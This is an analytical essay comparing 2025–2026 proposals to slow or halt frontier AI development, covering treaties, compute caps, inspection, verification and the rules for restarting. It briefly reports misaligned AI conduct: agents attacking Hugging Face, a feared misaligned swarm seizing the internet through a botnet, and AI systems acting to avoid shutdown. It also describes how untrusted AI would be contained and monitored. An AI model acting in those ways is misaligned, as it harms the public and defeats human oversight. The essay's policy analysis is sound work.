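In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) linked the letter to the attack on Hugging Face. On September 3, the state legislators behind some of the strictest American AI laws also urged companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*).

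A call to slow down leaves open what to restrict, what starts and ends the restriction, who checks that everyone complies, and what happens if one party cheats. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on these questions.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would be "likely a good thing" but did not offer to stop alone. The company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same verifiable conditions, according to a law firm's summary, Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*. By September Amodei, the head of the company, wanted developers to start slowing down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second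 is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because their abilities were limited. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

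This is a good argument about laboratory research, but institutions also take time to build. Governments could have spent the years since 2023 locating AI chips, training inspectors and talking to China, none of which required a capable model to study. They could also have done this without a pause, so Amodei's point about the pause itself mostly holds. His plan now depends on this kind of preparation, which governments did not do.

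The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do, and wants governments to require those competitors to take it too.

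In the second step, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult for competitors to make without government support. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

Training would continue throughout. A company would take as long as it needed to make a model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that the model was safe.

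Embedded evaluators could fix one weakness of outside review, since people who watch training as it happens depend less on what a company chooses to show. But this first step doesn't limit development by itself, because an evaluator can report that the company is going too fast and the company can still release its next model on schedule. Development slows only in the second and third steps, which no company can take alone.

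### Limiting what companies do with their chips

Researchers at the AI Futures Project have tried to turn pacing into rules an auditor could check. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers the US government four options.

1. A temporary pause, during which companies could, for example, use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for harmless uses, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
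3. A rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors.

They would start with the simplest measures and then add harder ones, choosing either the second or the third option. The second option's duty to publish is clever because without it an auditor would have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. If competitors can read all the code and results, a company gains much less by passing off ordinary development as safety work.

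They consider the fourth option ideal, if governments could carry it out competently. Their example of a limit is an existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>). The assessors would also need to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

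In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) develop the idea of controlling computing power. A company would log and classify every job that runs on its chips, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In their example, 64% of a company's computing power goes to improving its models' capabilities and 19% to serving customers. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on more durable measures.

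A cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities work becomes less restrictive as a company's total computing power grows. If a company cut that share from 64% to 15% but tripled its computing power every year, its capabilities work would be using as much computing power as before in about 16 months. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but it would also restrict some of the research that Amodei wants to do with the extra time.

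These rules would bind only American companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. China may then take longer than six months to catch up, but this gives no reason to expect it to stop once it does. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes two main ways to deal with this, holding back Chinese development or making a deal with China.

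### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a deal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it tells a story year by year, but this one describes what the group recommends, which it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, just in time to prevent a race to superintelligence, and postpone its arrival until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how two countries that expect each other to cheat could make such a deal. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design or make them. They would then find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of these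 chips. The chips would go to licensed sites, where each side's inspectors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan that would require frontier training centres to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers could stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices, and companies in many countries could catch up. Companies would also have less reason to race, because none could hope to win with a secret method.

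The two governments also set a ceiling on AI capability, which they raise together in the early 2030s as fast as they think is safe. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment and other problems.

Plan A is therefore a planned glide path, with a known destination, an agreed pace and a capability level at which to pause. During the long pause, people would not have to trust the AI fully. They would keep it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the plan caps AI below that level.

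The pause ends when people are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, which happens around 2040 in the story. They then give AI the final say over a few matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, but keep control of ordinary policy. Moving on to superintelligence requires still stronger proof, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if necessary. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

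Setting a condition rather than a date is sensible, but the condition would be hard to apply because AI systems would have done most of the research meant to show that they were trustworthy. The plan also ends in a deliberate handoff, so people who reject handoverism on principle would oppose the last step even if every earlier step had worked.

### Why Plan A does not go slower

Alexander gives several reasons for using the time quickly. Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to build its own superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once anyone can train a dangerous AI on university equipment, no inspector can verify a deal. The longer people wait, the longer they face other dangers,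 such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help them avoid.

The point about algorithms is also a common objection to the plan. Its rules slow the use of better algorithms, since a joint body decides which ones are too dangerous to use, but people can still look for new ones. If a government secretly used a method 67 times as efficient as the permitted ones, its hidden 1.5% of the world's chips would be as productive as all the world's chips running permitted methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would become 67 times as efficient in less than four years.

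Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, that the plan would make a runaway acceleration of AI research much faster if the deal broke down. Under Plan A, governments hold back software from about 2030 but let the stock of chips grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes such an acceleration about five times as fast. At that rate, an acceleration that would have taken a year before the chip growth would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 14 hours in 2040.

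Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a coded signal. China would build its own in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheated, the other would cut off the signal and destroy the cheater's data centres.

Forethought doubts that anyone could detect a violation and respond within days, but its more serious doubt is whether they would want to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, whereas this deal requires the side that was cheated to attack. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and destroying American data centres, knowing that it would probably lose its own in return. The attack would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots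 that could rebuild them, which would wreck much of both economies. A president who inherited the deal and was unsure about the danger might well hesitate for the few days that mattered.

Forethought tentatively prefers freezing the number of chips and limiting how fast software improves. If that failed, governments could bring more chips into use later, whereas nobody would willingly dismantle trillions of dollars' worth of data centres. This reasoning resembles Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct. The main drawback is that smaller models with better software may reason in ways people can't read, while larger models can more easily write out their reasoning. Software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought is unsure whether this is the safer approach.

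Political feasibility is the other large doubt. The story assumes a wise American government, but China behaves as the group thinks it really would. Alexander finds China's agreement plausible because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. China's lag also makes the deal hard to sell in Washington. Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, China would resume the race almost level. Asked for his overall view, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox's programme, "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time."

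### A halt well below the dangerous level

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would stop much earlier. Their November 2025 draft treaty aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project calls this approach Plan S.

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models.

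Inspectors could enforce this because large runs need thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second, they would need about two years to reach the upper limit, but only a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore do far more to prevent banned runs than to catch small runs that lacked approval.

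A fixed limit on training computation becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. So the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes training harder to monitor. Such research is much harder to police than a warehouse full of chips, because a few people with a whiteboard can do some of it.

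The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and each could use its intelligence agencies to check on the other. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would suppress AI development outside it where necessary. The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The great advantage of this approach on a gradual path is that nobody has to recognise the dangerous level of capability as it approaches. The limit is far below that level, so errors in measuring capability matter less. Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. People would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and the system of control could help authoritarian governments. The researchers believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient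 in 2025 but warned that further progress could weaken it, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

| Proposal | What it limits | What starts it | What ends it | Who checks | If somebody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Rate of unchecked progress | Company commitments, then agreements | Evaluators confirm each model's safeguards | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report it |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing power for capabilities | A set date, January 2027 | A more durable agreement | Independent auditors | Audits expose it |
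| AI Futures Project | Capability, under a rising ceiling | A US–China deal | Great confidence in alignment | Each country's inspectors | The other side destroys data centres |
| Scher and colleagues | Size of training runs, and research | A treaty | Superintelligence can be built safely | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions and suppression |

The choice between Plan A and a full halt depends largely on how stable a deal would be and how useful more capable AI would be, early on, for making AI safe. *Executive summary*, a blog post about Plan A, quotes Kokotajlo's group as saying that people should prefer the halt if they expect a stable deal and little early help from AI. Anyone who expects the deal to fail within fifteen years has reason to want the alignment work finished before then, while those who think brilliant but untrustworthy AI would produce worthless safety research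 have no reason to build it.

### The case against delay

Delay has drawbacks even if it goes perfectly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied to Bernie Sanders's call for a pause by listing what would stop, including medical breakthroughs, a rise in new businesses, and farming technology that helps feed people. Many of these gains come from using AI that already exists, which most of the proposals would allow, so the loss of benefits from future systems is a stronger objection.

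Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to estimate it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to bring the dangers of superintelligence to public attention, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching immediately and never, a launch that killed everyone with probability *x* would still lengthen the average life as long as

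(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

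(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

The table gives the resulting delay in years.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 4.6 |

In the model, slow safety progress can favour an early launch because waiting achieves little. Fast progress also keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. Yet if safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, the model implies that people should launch when there is still a 19% chance that everyone will die.

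That follows from counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the interests of future generations for other work, but the omission greatly affects the answer. Suppose the goal is instead for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the same kind of calculation implies waiting about 38 years instead of nine, until the risk is below 1%. The dispute over timing is therefore partly about ethics, and better forecasts of AI would not settle it.

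In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is available and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them.

Amodei gives a similar reason for pausing now rather than in 2023, and both arguments depend on people knowing when the late stage has begun. In Bostrom's model, AGI arrives at a definite moment and somebody launches it at a later one. He notes that real deployment may be continuous, and thinks his reasoning should still apply. But people could not agree on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. If each model is only slightly better than the last and already has millions of users, there may never be a clear point at which to start a pause planned for just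 before deployment.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when they needed it. An exemption for national security could push development into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could pile up during the pause, as Forethought fears. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading company uses its lead to do extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which is little time for the work he has in mind.

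### How a halt ends

A treaty that halts AI development temporarily risks making the halt permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. If a global ban worked, there would also be no competitor to force them to resume.

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, examines the rules for stopping AI (reported in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop*, 2026). It deals mainly with shutting down systems that are already running, but halting development raises many of the same problems. It opens with an order the US government gave Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models within ninety minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that fast, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government used export controls because it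 had no law designed for stopping AI.

Perez argues that a stop button is useless without institutions around it. Someone must have the authority to press it, and rules must establish what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. An escalator can simply stop, but a chemical plant must shut down in a safe order, and stopping one train affects others on the line. AI agents are even harder to stop, because several companies may control different parts of a system, copies may keep running elsewhere, and the system may act to avoid being stopped.

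He tested this on 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had classified independently. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. When there was no usable way to stop it, the missing part was legal or institutional four times out of five. The first figure may exaggerate the failure rate, since people are less likely to record an incident that somebody stopped before it did harm. The second is more useful because it suggests that better technical switches would solve only a small part of the problem.

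Perez also surveyed 39 laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, which would fill one gap by establishing who has that authority.

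The rules for restarting can matter as much as the limit. Suppose the United States and China jointly run a halt and vote on it once a year, and each independently has a 50% chance of wanting to end it. If both must agree to *lift* the halt, it has a 25% chance of ending each year and lasts four years on average. If the governments hold the same views but must both agree to *renew* the halt, it has a 75% chance of ending each year and lasts about 16 months on average.

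People who fear catastrophe will want the first rule, and those who fear a permanent ban will want the second. A compromise could tie restarting to evidence. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale in October, when it resumed frontier training without the live internet access that had led to the pause. For a global halt, negotiators would have to specify the tests, choose who runs them, and raise the limit in stages so that stockpiled chips and new algorithms did not all come into use at once.

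Governments would do better to agree on the conditions for a restart before the halt begins. By the time the halt is due to end, each government will know whether a restart favours its own companies, and will have a reason to interpret the evidence in whichever way helps those companies.
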